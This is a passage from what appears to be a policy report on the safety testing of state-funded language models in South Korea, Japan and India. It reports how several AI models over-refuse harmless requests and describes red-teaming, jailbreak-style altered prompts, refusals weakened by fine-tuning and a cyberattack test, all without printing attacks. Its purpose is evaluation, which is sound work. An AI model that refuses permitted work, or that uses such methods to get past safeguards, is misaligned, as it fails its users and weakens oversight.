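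Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch* (2026) reported in August that the institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, including for their ability to carry out cyberattacks, but had never tested one before release. South Korea's government had no legal or institutional channel for receiving and inspecting unreleased models. The ministry did not answer when the newspaper asked whether it would introduce pre-release tests.

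The ministry defended its record on publishing results by saying that governments rarely evaluate commercial models and publish the results. It counted two joint projects by Britain and the United States and none by Japan, Singapore, the European Union, Canada, France or Australia. South Korea had at least published its results for Kakao's Kanana. This is a fair defence of the institute's openness, but it does not address the timing of its tests, because a test after release cannot stop a developer from publishing dangerous weights.

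#### The Kanana evaluation

The ministry presented South Korea's first AI model safety evaluation on 29 December 2025. According to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025), the ministry used the country's own evaluation tools to compare Kanana Essence 1.5 with two foreign models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3. Kanana scored higher than both on various safety benchmarks. The ministry wanted to improve its ability to test advanced systems with its own tools, partly to contribute to a ten-member international network that works on such tests.

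MLex's summary gives no scores and does not list the hazards tested. A search did not find the ministry's own Korean release, which may include these details. It is therefore unclear how much Kanana won by, or whether the questions concerned insults, self-harm, weapons or something else.

The choice of rivals also limits what the result shows. Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 came out in 2024, and their developers had released newer models by the time of the test. Both models work only with text, whereas MLex describes Kanana Essence 1.5 as multimodal. The comparison therefore cannot have covered image handling, even if the ministry tested Kanana on images separately.

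The tools may have included AssurAI, a Korean safety dataset published the month before the results came out (Lim, Han and colleagues, *AssurAI*, 2025). It covers 35 risk factors and takes Korean society and culture into account. KAIST, a leading science university, built it with TTA, Kakao and others. Nothing published confirms that the ministry used it. If it did, Kakao's model passed a test that Kakao had helped build.

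TTA, which took part in AssurAI, is also one of the national contest's two supervisors, so it already had a Korean safety test when the ministry ran its first evaluation in January 2026. The sources of the safety questions in the NIA benchmark are unpublished, so AssurAI may have contributed to it.

The Kanana evaluation is evidence that the state could test a Korean company's model and publish a comparison with rivals. Passing it was not a condition of contest support, since Kakao was not one of the five teams. The ministry published the comparison about two weeks before it announced the results of the first contest evaluation, but it did not publish a similar comparison of the five contest models.

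A web search found no published safety test of a contest model by the institute. The institute may have tested some without announcing it, since it evaluates Korean models and Money Today did not name the 42 models. It would not need a team's permission to test a model with open weights, because it could download a copy.

### The safety institutes of Japan and India

Japan set up AISI in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under METI. The slides by 鶴岡 list its duties as research and standards for safety evaluation, evaluation methods, and cooperation with institutes abroad, including those of Britain and the United States. The list includes no power to order a company to hand over a model.

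METI is one of ten government bodies linked to AISI, along with the police and the defence ministry. METI could use this link if it wanted AISI to test GENIAC models. AISI's only visible involvement in GENIAC so far is a researcher who sat on the jury for the safety prize.

Japan's AISI has focused on helping companies test their own systems. Its *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026) groups the institute's main actions under evaluation methods and guides, standards and conformity assessment, international cooperation, and work with industry. The institute also plans a shared environment for safety evaluation, with an automatic red-teaming tool and test datasets.

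A task force has studied how to use and improve this environment since October 2025. Its members include the telecoms company NTT and SB Intuitions, SoftBank's developer of language models. Its report, AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書（2025年度版）* (2026), warns that an unsafe system can harm users and its developer's reputation, while a safe but inconvenient one loses its users and becomes too expensive to run. The task force spent its first year identifying problems and plans further functions from the 2026 fiscal year.

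The companies should help make the tools easier to use, because they know what slows their engineers down. The companies also have an interest in tests that are cheap and easy to pass. That may not matter much while the tools are voluntary, but NEDO would need to guard against this if it made passing the tests a condition of payment.

In August 2025, Japan's AISI and the safety institutes of Britain, Singapore and South Korea were jointly testing models by two foreign developers, Google and Mistral AI, with attention to language and cultural risks, according to MLex's *Google, Mistral AI models tested for language, cultural risks*. The South Korean ministry's August 2026 count included no published Japanese evaluation of a commercial model. This suggests that AISI had not published an evaluation of a GENIAC model either, though the count might exclude university-built models.

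India's institute is the least documented of the three. In July 2025 the government described it as part of the work to coordinate responsible AI. That description includes no right to inspect models, but it is too general to show what the institute is allowed to do. A web search found no government safety tests of models by Sarvam or BharatGen.

Sachdeva suggests that an AI safety institute under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar could oversee and certify Indian models before the public uses them. Sachdeva was writing more than a year after the ministry announced the institute, and still describes this as a future step. India could make certification a condition of funding by tying the last instalment of a developer's computing credits to it. The institute would need enough staff to test up to 20 models, some of which handle speech or medical data.

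### What each kind of check would miss

A company's own tests cover only what the company chose to measure. In August 2026, Kakao used AssurAI to test two of its small Kanana-2 models on its in-house platform, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation*. Open Source For You's *Kanana-2 Outscores Gemma And Qwen On AI Safety* reports scores of 0.70 for both Kanana models, 0.68 and 0.66 for Google's smaller and larger Gemma models, and 0.58 and 0.62 for Alibaba's Qwen models.

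Kakao's published figures are useful, and more specific than what is known of the state's 2025 test. But Kakao ran its own test, on questions it had helped to write, and its lead over the smaller Gemma was only 0.02. Before accepting such a result as proof of safety, a funder would also need to know whether Kakao's other models had done worse and whether anyone else could repeat the test.

Document review can uncover facts that talking to the model would not. Training logs showed where Naver's encoders came from, and invoices can show that a Japanese developer spent its subsidy on something else. Logs might also show that a team skipped safety training, but they cannot show how well such training worked. A developer could document a careful filter for messages about suicide, and an expert could approve it, without either noticing that it fails when a teenager writes in slang.

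When the state runs a benchmark, every model answers the same questions and the developer cannot leave out bad results. The Kanana evaluation and the NIA benchmark both worked this way. However, real misuse rarely looks like a list of questions. A criminal whose request for malware is refused may split it into ten harmless-looking steps, but a benchmark that asks one question at a time would record only the refusal. It would also miss most failures by agents, which can do damage through their actions even when their written answers are polite.

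A hands-on test can follow the model through those steps. Money Today describes one by Britain's institute, which received a model from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, before release and had it attack a simulated company network. The attack had 32 stages and would have taken experts about 20 hours. The model completed it in two of ten attempts. At that rate, a single attempt would have had about an 80 per cent chance of failing, and a tester who stopped there might have concluded that the model could not carry out the attack.

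Such tests are expensive and cover only the danger the testers chose. The British test, for example, would not show how the model responds to a user in distress.

Hands-on tests of dangerous capabilities are also most useful before release, when the developer can still fix a fault or keep the weights private. At a meeting on 4 August 2026, the White House and American AI companies discussed giving government testers up to 30 days with the most capable closed models before release. They also discussed exempting models with open weights. If South Korea copied that exemption, pre-release testing would not cover the contest's open models.

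A month of testing would fit into South Korea's six-month rounds if the teams finished training earlier. It would be harder in Japan, where a month is a sixth of a typical GENIAC project. However, a developer there must already give NEDO about a month's notice of a press release. AISI could test the model during that month if NEDO passed on the notice and the developer agreed to share its weights.

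## What funded developers publish about safety

The teams in South Korea's contest publish very different amounts about the safety of their models. LG AI Research reported its first contest model's scores on a 2,260-question safety test that it wrote itself. SK Telecom's report on its first model contains no safety test. Both companies worked for the same ministry to the same deadline, and both passed the January 2026 evaluation, so the contest's rules probably do not specify what a team must publish about safety. The ministry may, however, have received unpublished documents.

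The comparison covers only South Korean models: two from LG, two from SK Telecom, and one family from KT, a telecoms company that the ministry did not select in 2025. It cannot show how Upstage or the funded developers in India and Japan report on safety.

### Five questions for each document

Developers describe a model mainly in its technical report and its model card, a shorter page that they post beside the download files. The same five questions apply to both:

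- Does the developer report a safety test?
- Which hazards does the test cover?
- Does the developer give the method as well as the scores?
- Did anyone outside the company test the model?
- Did the release depend on the result?

The method matters because a score means little to a reader who does not know the test questions. The answer to the last question shows whether the model's release depended on the test.

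The table applies the questions to two LG AI Research documents, the *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) and the second model's card, *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, and to SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026).

| Question | K-EXAONE (report) | K-EXAONE 2.0 (model card) | A.X K1 (report) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test | KGC-Safety and WildJailbreak | KGC-Safety and ROK-Fortress | None |
| Hazards | Violence, self-harm, misinformation, crime, Korean political and historical disputes, evasion of AI safeguards | Not described on the card | None |
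| Method | Number and type of questions, an example, the judging model | Left to a separate technical report | None |
| Scores out of 100 | 96.1 and 89.9 | 99.8 and 89.5 | None |
| Outside tester | None named | None named | None named |
| Release condition | None stated | None stated | None stated |

The last two rows are the same for every model. LG's AI Ethics Committee did verify K-EXAONE's safety and reliability, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG Unveils Proprietary AI Foundation Model "K-ExaOne," Ranks 7th Globally*. The technical report does not mention the committee or a score the model had to reach, so it is unclear whether the committee could have stopped the release.

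### K-EXAONE's safety categories

LG AI Research argues that existing lists of AI risks are mostly Western and miss what is sensitive in Korean society. It therefore wrote its own list, the Korea-Augmented Universal Taxonomy (K-AUT), which sorts harms into four domains and 226 narrower risk areas.

Each domain has its own sources for judging what counts as harm. Universal Human Values covers threats to life, dignity and rights, such as encouraging self-harm, and uses United Nations declarations. Social Safety covers misinformation, religious conflict and help with crime, and uses research findings, expert guidelines and national law. Korean Sensitivity covers historical and territorial disputes, and uses the constitution, laws such as the National Security Act, and settled historical fact. Future Risk covers newer problems, such as bypassing a model's safeguards or manipulating digital identities.

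These categories fit harmful output and local norms well, two of the four meanings of safety. They give less attention to dangerous capabilities. The list includes help with crime, but none of LG's published examples mentions malware or weapons. The report does not print all 226 risk areas, so some may cover these topics.

In the Korean domain, a model can lose marks for repeating propaganda that the National Security Act forbids. A high score therefore partly reflects compliance with Korean law, and a developer in another country might not consider the same answer unsafe.

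### How the KGC-Safety test works

LG turned the list into a test, the Korean Global Civic Safety Benchmark (KGC-Safety), with ten questions for each risk area. Judging by the totals, four of the ten are plain requests, two are adversarial (the user tries to trick the model), two run over several turns of conversation, and two test the model in other languages.

In one published example about discrimination against people who fled North Korea, the user asserts that they were never citizens and asks how the law should classify them differently. An answer fails if it denies or distorts their legal status as South Korean citizens with equal rights. The question is useful because it contains no slur and sounds almost bureaucratic, so a filter for offensive words would miss it.

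Each risk area has five criteria, and an answer that breaks any one of them fails. LG gave the question, the answer and the criteria to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which returned a pass or a fail. The score is the percentage of answers that passed.

| Domain | Risk areas | K-EXAONE | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | EXAONE 4.0 (LG's earlier model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
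| Universal Human Values | 55 | 97.5 | 94.6 | 76.0 | 71.1 | 63.6 |
| Social Safety | 75 | 96.9 | 96.9 | 77.5 | 70.1 | 57.2 |
| Korean Sensitivity | 60 | 94.3 | 86.3 | 71.0 | 63.5 | 60.7 |
| Future Risk | 36 | 95.0 | 90.3 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| All | 226 | 96.1 | 92.5 | 73.0 | 66.2 | 58.0 |

A score of 96.1 means that K-EXAONE gave unacceptable answers to about 88 of 2,260 questions. Its weakest domain was Korean Sensitivity, where it failed about 34 of 600.

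LG's earlier model came last in every domain except Future Risk, trailing both Chinese models even on Korean Sensitivity. A model is not safer for Korean users just because a Korean company built it. The improvement between the two LG models more likely came from training. In the last stage of K-EXAONE's training, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, and LG scored them using fixed rules and a model that rated them on several dimensions. Training then made the better answers more likely. Safety was one of five areas in this stage, alongside chat, following instructions, using tools and creative writing.

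### How much LG's scores prove

K-EXAONE came first on LG's own test but second on WildJailbreak, a public test of harmful prompts, where it scored 89.9 against 98.2 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. About one in ten of its answers there was unsafe, compared with one in 55 for the OpenAI model. The different rankings do not mean that LG rigged its test, which includes Korean matters that WildJailbreak leaves out. But LG knew the test's categories while training the model and does not disclose whether its safety training data covered the same 226 risk areas.

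For WildJailbreak, LG used another automatic judge, a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Automatic judges make a test of this size affordable, but they make mistakes. LG AI Research had human experts review every question in its coding benchmark and replace unsuitable ones. It describes no such review for KGC-Safety, and no comparison of the judge's decisions with human ones. To check the KGC-Safety score before relying on it, a funder could have Korean lawyers and counsellors mark a few hundred of the same answers.

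Ten questions are also too few to judge a single risk area. A model that fails a quarter of questions about defectors would still have about a 6 per cent chance of passing all ten. The test works better as a broad measure, and LG sensibly reports results only for the four domains.

The scores also depend on whether K-EXAONE reasons at length before answering or responds directly, which is faster and cheaper. Without reasoning, its KGC-Safety score fell from 96.1 to 88.4, which is about three times as many failures, while its WildJailbreak score rose slightly, from 89.9 to 91.6. LG's report is useful because it gives both sets of figures, since a company that turned off reasoning to save money would be running a model with a different safety record.

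The Asia Business Daily reported an average of 97.83 for K-EXAONE on KGC-Safety across the four domains, but the report's total is 96.1, and the unweighted average of its four domain scores is 95.9. The newspaper's figure for gpt-oss-120b, 92.48, matches the report. LG may have tested a slightly different version of its model or rerun the test.

### K-EXAONE 2.0 and the open licence

LG released K-EXAONE 2.0 on 31 July 2026. Its model card lists 24 benchmarks, two of them on safety, and shows the earlier model's results beside the new ones. LG AI Research says the second safety test, ROK-Fortress, measures safety in geopolitically sensitive contexts.

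| Model | KGC-Safety | ROK-Fortress |
|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | 99.8 | 89.5 |
| K-EXAONE | 96.1 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 92.0 | 86.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.8 | 47.6 |

The first K-EXAONE scored 96.1 on LG's own safety test but 60.9 on ROK-Fortress, well behind Qwen3.5. Its technical report includes only the higher score. A high score on one safety test evidently does not ensure a high score on another, so a funder that accepted one test chosen by the developer could miss a serious weakness.

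LG has twice disclosed an older model's poor score alongside a newer model's better one. It reported EXAONE 4.0's 58.0 on KGC-Safety beside K-EXAONE's 96.1, and K-EXAONE's 60.9 on ROK-Fortress beside its successor's 89.5. The disclosures are welcome, but LG made each one only when it had a better model to show, and people may have been using the older one for months.

The score of 99.8 also suggests that KGC-Safety will soon stop being useful to LG. If the test has kept its size, K-EXAONE 2.0 failed about five questions. An automatic judge that misread 1% of the answers would get about 23 wrong. LG's next model could not show a real improvement on this test.

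Herald Business reported that the release came before the ministry's second evaluation. Anyone could therefore download the weights before the ministry announced the results in August, and a poor safety mark could not have kept the model private.

LG also changed the licence. The first K-EXAONE's licence banned illegal use, misinformation, discriminatory content and harm to people. If a user broke these terms, LG could end the agreement, and the user then had to destroy every copy and prove it in writing. K-EXAONE 2.0 uses Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence with no such rules on harmful use. In the card, LG still tells users not to engage in malicious activity, but the licence gives it no matching right to act against those who do.

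LG would have struggled to enforce the old licence terms against an anonymous user. They were more useful against a registered company, such as one that built a harassment service on the model. LG AI Research says it changed the licence to promote openness and adoption. The ministry also wanted this when it praised the teams' open-source policies in 2025. LG's legal control over misuse fell as its safety scores rose, and a checklist based only on scores would not show that loss of control.

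The LG AI Research card repeats the first report's list of limitations almost word for word. Both state that the model may produce personal, harmful, biased, false or outdated answers, which is true of nearly every language model. A hospital or school cannot learn from this list which kinds of question K-EXAONE 2.0 still handles badly, even though LG must have the failed answers from its own tests.

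### SK Telecom's A.X K1 and A.X K2

SK Telecom evaluated A.X K1, its first contest model, in seven categories: mathematics, code, knowledge, Korean, following instructions, long texts and agents. None of the 23 benchmark scores in the main results table is for safety, and the appendix has no safety tests either.

The rest of the SK Telecom report does not discuss safety either. The company used about 7.5 million examples to teach the model how to respond, which it sorts into mathematics, code, science and knowledge, following instructions, tool use and a general group. The general group may contain examples of refusing dangerous requests, but the report does not describe any. The limitations section covers network constraints, the computing budget and the model's inability to handle images.

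The final stage of training is the clearest illustration. SK Telecom used reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward for good answers. The total reward was the sum of two parts:

*R*(total) = *R*(correct) + *R*(format)

The first part was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The second was 0 if the model used the markers for its reasoning properly and −1 if it did not. No term penalised harmful answers, so a correct answer in the right format earned the maximum of 1 whatever its subject. This omission probably had little practical effect, because the prompts came from instruction-following exercises, which seldom include dangerous requests. But this stage could not have taught the model to refuse such requests.

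Two passages relate more closely to safety. SK Telecom anonymised its training data, which protects the people named in it. It also hoped the model would speed the adoption of "trustworthy AI" in Korea, but did not explain what would make the model trustworthy.

The missing test does not show that A.X K1 was unsafe. SK Telecom shared the top mark with LG on the NIA benchmark in January, so the model cannot have done very badly on the benchmark's safety questions. SK Telecom may also have tested the model privately. A.X K1 could also have learned some tendency to refuse harmful requests from the open models whose answers SK Telecom used to train it. Readers cannot tell from the report which of these happened.

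Safety has a larger place in SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report*, published in August 2026. Reinforcement learning for this model rewarded safety together with following instructions, matching human preferences, and using tools as an agent, whereas the reward for A.X K1 measured only correctness and format. This comparison doesn't show whether SK Telecom also tested A.X K2's safety.

The report also describes how SK Telecom removed personal information. Before training, the company used a program to find email addresses, phone numbers and similar details in the text it had collected itself. The program replaced each one with a label for that type of detail, so the surrounding sentence still made sense. SK Telecom did not repeat this for public datasets, reasoning that their publishers had already dealt with personal information. The model's privacy protection therefore depends partly on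 how carefully those publishers cleaned their data.

### KT's Mi:dm 2.0 outside the contest

KT published a safety evaluation although it did not have a place in the contest. KT's *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes two models that anyone may use commercially. They have 11.5 billion and 2.3 billion parameters, far fewer than A.X K1's 519 billion.

Before training, KT passed Korean web pages through eight filters. The sixth was a classifier trained on the company's own list of Korean toxic and biased content, and the last removed personal information. KT also kept its customers' data out of the training material. SK Telecom, by contrast, chose web pages for A.X K2 by scoring them for educational value and, in later stages, for difficulty. A filter for educational value might let through a well-written but hateful essay that a toxicity filter would probably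 catch.

After training, KT tested the models on scenarios from three risk groups, and its report also covers red-teaming. KT uses two rates, "Not Unsafe" and "Not Over-Refuse". The second appears to measure how often a model avoids refusing a harmless request, such as a nurse's question about which common painkillers are dangerous together.

LG's test does not measure whether a model refuses too much. A model that refused all 2,260 questions in KGC-Safety would probably score close to 100, because a refusal rarely breaks any of the criteria. LG argues that K-EXAONE's safety came without a significant loss of performance on ordinary tasks, and the model's scores on other benchmarks support this. But those benchmarks cover mathematics, code and general knowledge, not the borderline questions where a cautious model is most likely to refuse too much.

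A grant condition based on safety scores alone could therefore push developers to build models that refuse too readily. If the ministry set a minimum score on a test like LG's, it would also need to set one on a test like KT's.

### Why the reports differ

The simplest explanation is that the contest does not specify what technical reports must say about safety. If the teams' agreements had required a published safety test, A.X K1's report would have broken SK Telecom's agreement, but the ministry kept the company in the contest in January, and it came first in August. Either the agreements had no such requirement or the ministry did not enforce it.

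The reports also differ in how they mention state support. SK Telecom gives the numbers of two government grants, one through NIPA, which oversees the contest, and one for data through the National Information Society Agency. LG AI Research describes the programme in its introduction but gives no grant number. The ministry does not seem to have given the teams a common template for their public reports, let alone one with a section on safety.

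Unpublished submissions could explain part of the difference. The ministry's experts praised LG's handling of AI risks in the second evaluation, so they must have received some safety material. SK Telecom may have submitted a full safety file without publishing it, in which case the ministry's requirements could be stricter than the public reports suggest. But a company that downloads A.X K1 to build a customer service assistant could not read that file, so the people most exposed to the model's faults would still not know about them.

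LG and SK Telecom wrote the first two reports at almost the same time, so timing does not explain the gap between them. LG consulted one of its online sources on 31 December 2025, and SK Telecom consulted several on 6 January 2026. Time pressure is a more plausible cause. SK Telecom had about four months for the whole project and spent 73 days of that on the main training run. A hurried team might well drop a test worth about 2 of the contest's 100 points. But LG found time for its test in the same contest, and it had an advantage that SK Telecom may have lacked.

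That advantage was an existing safety programme. LG AI Research's *Proving Safety, Ensuring Trust*, an article on its yearly AI ethics report, says the company developed K-AUT independently and runs a system that tracks legal risks in training data. Together with the ethics committee, this suggests that LG's safety reporting came from the company's own practice. KT's evaluation also suggests that company practice led to the reporting, because the contest could not have required anything of KT. The evidence is weak because it covers only three companies, but it fits company habits better than state rules.

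Publicity probably mattered as well. LG came first in its own safety test and put the result in its press statement, alongside rivals' lower scores. SK Telecom emphasised mathematics and Korean, where A.X K1 did well. Companies have reason to publish only strong safety scores, because a weak score is bad publicity and the contest's known rules don't penalise publishing none. The published scores are therefore probably better than those of the models as a whole.

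LG and SK Telecom chose many of their performance tests separately, but their reports have 13 in common, perhaps because the ministry was scoring every team on shared global benchmarks. On the long-text test AA-LCR, for example, LG's K-EXAONE scored 53.5 and SK Telecom's A.X K1 scored 36.0, so readers can see which model handled long documents better. The reports share no safety test. Buyers could compare the models on safety in the same way if the ministry required every team to publish results on the same safety test and the same test of needless refusals before the February 2027 evaluation.

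## What independent tests of state-backed models found

South Korea's ministry does not appear to require its teams to publish results on a common safety test, but university researchers have run safety tests on models by four of the five companies it selected in 2025. The results vary widely. On one set of Korean questions, a Naver model gave harmful answers 10 per cent of the time and an SK Telecom model 43 per cent. India's IT ministry has itself tested an older Sarvam model. A web search found no outside safety test of a model known to have been funded by Japan's GENIAC programme. All these tests measured the behaviour of particular versions and cannot show whether a funding rule caused it.

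### The Seoul National University comparison

In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025), Chae, Kim and colleagues at Seoul National University examined the common claim that a homegrown model serves its own country best. They define a sovereign model as one developed by a domestic institution, usually in line with national plans or with public funding. Its training data must also reflect local language and culture, and its makers must present it as a national alternative to the dominant, mostly English-centred models.

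The study compared ten models in English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian. Eight were sovereign by this definition: two each from Mistral AI (France) and Alibaba (China), and one each from Naver and LG AI Research (South Korea), SCBX (Thailand) and AI Sweden. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 were the baselines.

Chae and colleagues do not list which models received government funding. They describe AI Sweden as a national research centre, which suggests public support. LG and Naver won places in South Korea's contest in 2025, but the versions of their models that were tested came out in 2024, so the contest cannot have funded them. Chae and colleagues mention India's BharatGen but did not test it. The researchers' grants came partly from the ministry that runs South Korea's contest.

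#### Cultural fit

The first test used 787 multiple-choice questions, many from citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams. GPT-4o scored 87.6 per cent on the Korean questions, ahead of Naver's HyperCLOVA X with 71.7 and LG's EXAONE 3.0 with 44.8. EXAONE was still the best of the six small models in Korean. The Thai and Swedish developers had trained Llama 3 further on local data, but neither of their models beat the original on questions about its own region.

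Across all ten models, accuracy averaged 77.3 per cent in each developer's home language and 65.0 per cent in the other languages. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.108), and the questions were not equally hard in every language.

Fifteen native speakers rated the models' answers to questions about local customs and their continuations of well-known novels, without knowing which model had written each text. The three Korean raters gave GPT-4o 4.8 out of 5 for cultural fit on the questions and HyperCLOVA X 4.3, but HyperCLOVA X scored higher on the continuations, 4.7 to 4.3. Both Korean models wrongly advised wedding guests to wear traditional dress. The raters were few and often disagreed, so small gaps in the scores mean little.

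#### Safety

For the safety test, the researchers wrote ten harmful requests, two each on crime, exploitation, hate speech, self-harm and sensitive history. They gave the models each request as written and then in 75 altered forms designed to get past safeguards.

| Model | Developer | Harmful answers to 10 original requests | Harmful answers to 750 altered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | 1 | 14.5% |
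| Llama 3 8B | Meta | 0 | 15.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | Alibaba | 0 | 32.3% |
| Typhoon (Llama 3 8B) | SCBX | 1 | 34.0% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | LG AI Research | 1 | 36.5% |
| Mistral Large 123B | Mistral AI | 2 | 56.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | Alibaba | 0 | 61.5% |
| Nordic Llama 3 8B | AI Sweden | 5 | 70.8% |
| Ministral 8B | Mistral AI | 2 | 73.6% |

The published safety results leave out GPT-4o and HyperCLOVA X, so they cover only one Korean model.

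The most informative comparison is between Llama 3 8B and the two models built from it, Typhoon and a Nordic model. Typhoon's rate of harmful answers was about twice that of the original. Chae and colleagues describe the increase for both models as two to three times, but by their own figures the Nordic model's rate was about four and a half times the original's. Further training on local text seems to have weakened the refusals that Meta had built in. Japan's GENIAC accepts existing models that the applicant trains further, so a reviewer there could not assume that a model was safe because the original was.

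Safety documentation did not predict the results well. Chae and colleagues found no documented safety measures for the Thai and Swedish models, while LG and Mistral AI had published some. Yet Thailand's Typhoon did slightly better than LG's EXAONE, and Mistral AI's Ministral did worst of all. A funder that asked only for a description of safety measures would have preferred Ministral to Typhoon.

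The 750 altered requests come from only ten originals, so one badly handled topic could raise a model's rate of harmful answers considerably. The researchers print the requests in English, do not mention translating them, and do not explain who or what judged an answer harmful. They acknowledge that they used only one method of attack and that others might change the ranking.

The researchers conclude that homegrown models often fall short of what their supporters promise, and that confidence in an untested claim can lead developers to neglect safety. They still see value in national models as a way to support less common languages, because Llama 3 and Ministral, which had little or no training in Korean, did badly on Korean questions.

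### A Korean test with images

*KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models that accept images as well as text. Its benchmark has 14,135 items in 11 categories of harm. About 1,650 adapt an existing English test to Korean, and the rest come from Korean social issues and historical disputes. Three of the models are by companies that won places in the 2025 contest.

| Model | Developer | Harmful answers, adapted items | Refusals, adapted items | Harmful answers, Korean issues | Refusals, Korean issues |
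|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X-4.0-VL-Light | SK Telecom | 61.6% | 4.7% | 43.0% | 2.0% |
| VARCO-VISION-2.0 | NC AI | 42.9% | 17.3% | 28.6% | 26.8% |
| HyperCLOVA X THINK | Naver | 29.4% | 38.0% | 10.4% | 51.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 44.7% | 19.0% | 48.6% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | 36.4% | 20.7% | 32.8% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | OpenAI | 13.3% | 60.6% | 14.5% | 41.9% |

SK Telecom's model had the highest rate of harmful answers of all 12 on the adapted items. On the Korean issues it was also the worst in the weapons category, which covers firearms, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. There, 78.9 per cent of its answers were harmful, against 18.9 per cent for Naver's model. The weapons category is the closest any of these tests comes to measuring dangerous capabilities, but it shows only whether a model gives a harmful answer, not whether that answer would help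 an attacker.

Naver's model had a low rate of harmful answers, but it refused about half the Korean items, which made it much less useful. Kim and colleagues also found that the models that refused most on this test tended to refuse harmless requests in a separate set. A rule that counted only harmful answers would rank Naver's model first despite its loss of usefulness.

On the adapted items, Naver's model and Microsoft's Phi-4 have identical results in five of the 11 categories and are within two points of each other in the rest. On the Korean issues, the two models differ greatly. The match on the adapted items may be a coincidence or an error in the data, so the results on the Korean issues are the better guide to Naver's model.

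The three Korean models' connection to public funding is also uncertain. Kim and colleagues cite 2025 documents for all three and do not link any of them to the contest. SK Telecom's model cannot be A.X K1, the company's first contest entry, because A.X K1 does not handle images.

KT, a competitor of SK Telecom, employs several of the co-authors and paid for half the work through a joint research centre. The benchmark is therefore independent of the three developers but not of their industry. Kim and colleagues have released it to verified researchers, who can check whether KT's involvement affected the results.

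The researchers also tested three guard models, or safety filters, which missed between 19 and 53 per cent of the unsafe items, depending on the filter and the test set. A ministry could not safely fund a weak model and rely on an existing filter to make up for it.

### Tests of Indian and Japanese models

A web search found no test of a Sarvam model published by India's safety institute, but its parent ministry, MeitY, has published one. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) covers five open-weight models, including Sarvam's 24-billion-parameter model. Sarvam's model and Google's Gemma 2 27B shared the top score of 80 per cent on a combined index of safety and fairness. All five models refused every harmful request in the multilingual test, which covered English, Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Bengali. Scores ranged from 20 to 100 per cent on questions about India's digital identity and payment systems,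 where models lost marks both for helping with fraud and for refusing to explain how to enrol.

This test is not independent, because the ministry subsidises Sarvam and plans to take a stake in it. It was also out of date when it appeared, because Sarvam had published its 105-billion-parameter model five months earlier.

The perfect refusal scores are hard to accept as proof of safety. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (*IndicSafe*, 2026) gave ten models 6,000 prompts in 12 South Asian languages and classed 18.7 per cent of the answers as unsafe. A prompt received the same verdict in all 12 languages only 12.8 per cent of the time. That standard is strict, since a model that gave its usual kind of answer 85 per cent of the time in each language would match across all 12 only about 14 per cent of the time. But the result still shows that a model that answers a prompt safely in English may not do so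 in Odia.

*IndicSafe* has a stronger design than MeitY's refusal test. Native speakers translated its prompts, and 18 bilingual annotators checked a sample of 3,000 automatic verdicts. MeitY's test had 50 harmful prompts and relied on keywords and a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, for scoring. However, *IndicSafe* tested no Indian-built model, so its result is a reason to doubt MeitY's method but not evidence against Sarvam.

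Japan has a suitable safety test but little published evidence on funded models. *AnswerCarefully* (2025), a set of sensitive questions in Japanese with reference answers, showed significant differences among 12 models in use in Japan. Training LLM-jp-13B-v2.0, a Japanese model, on similar material greatly reduced its harmful answers without making it less useful on ordinary questions. The work dates from June 2025, too early to cover models from GENIAC's third and fourth cycles. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives results for the newer LLM-jp-4 model on 336 of the questions, but the model's developers ran that test themselves. Kim and colleagues ran a Japanese version of their benchmark, but only on seven foreign models.

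### Agreement with the developers' own results

No outside test covers the same version of a model as a developer's published safety score, so the two kinds of evidence cannot directly contradict each other. LG reported 96.1 for K-EXAONE on its own safety test, while Chae and colleagues found that 36.5 per cent of answers from EXAONE 3.0, a much smaller model released more than a year earlier, were harmful. LG's own score of 58.0 for EXAONE 4.0, an intermediate version, is consistent with weak early models and later improvement. SK Telecom's first contest report contained no safety test, and the outside result for its image model is a reason to want one.

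LG's 2,260 questions cover far more subjects than Chae and colleagues' ten English requests, so LG's test is the better guide to what an ordinary Korean user will encounter. Chae and colleagues' test shows more about what happens when someone deliberately tries to defeat the safeguards, and LG had no part in choosing the requests.

*KSAFE-MM* is the most trustworthy of the three for judging a Korean model. It uses Korean material, includes deliberate attempts to defeat safeguards, and reports refusals. It also checks its automatic judges against human annotators, who agreed with them 81.3 per cent of the time on 300 answers, while LG reports no such check.

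The percentages depend on the judging rule. Kim and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if either of two judging models flagged it, which gave an average of 30.9 per cent across the 12 models on the Korean issues. Requiring both to agree would have cut the average to 13.8 per cent, though the safest and least safe models were the same under both rules. Automatic judges are also imperfect in Japanese. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) reviews earlier work in which the correlation between GPT-4's safety scores and human scores was only 0.57 to 0.68. A funder could therefore use such a test to find the worst model in a group, but a pass mark of, say, 20 per cent would mean little unless the rules also specified how answers are judged.

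### What a score can show about a funding rule

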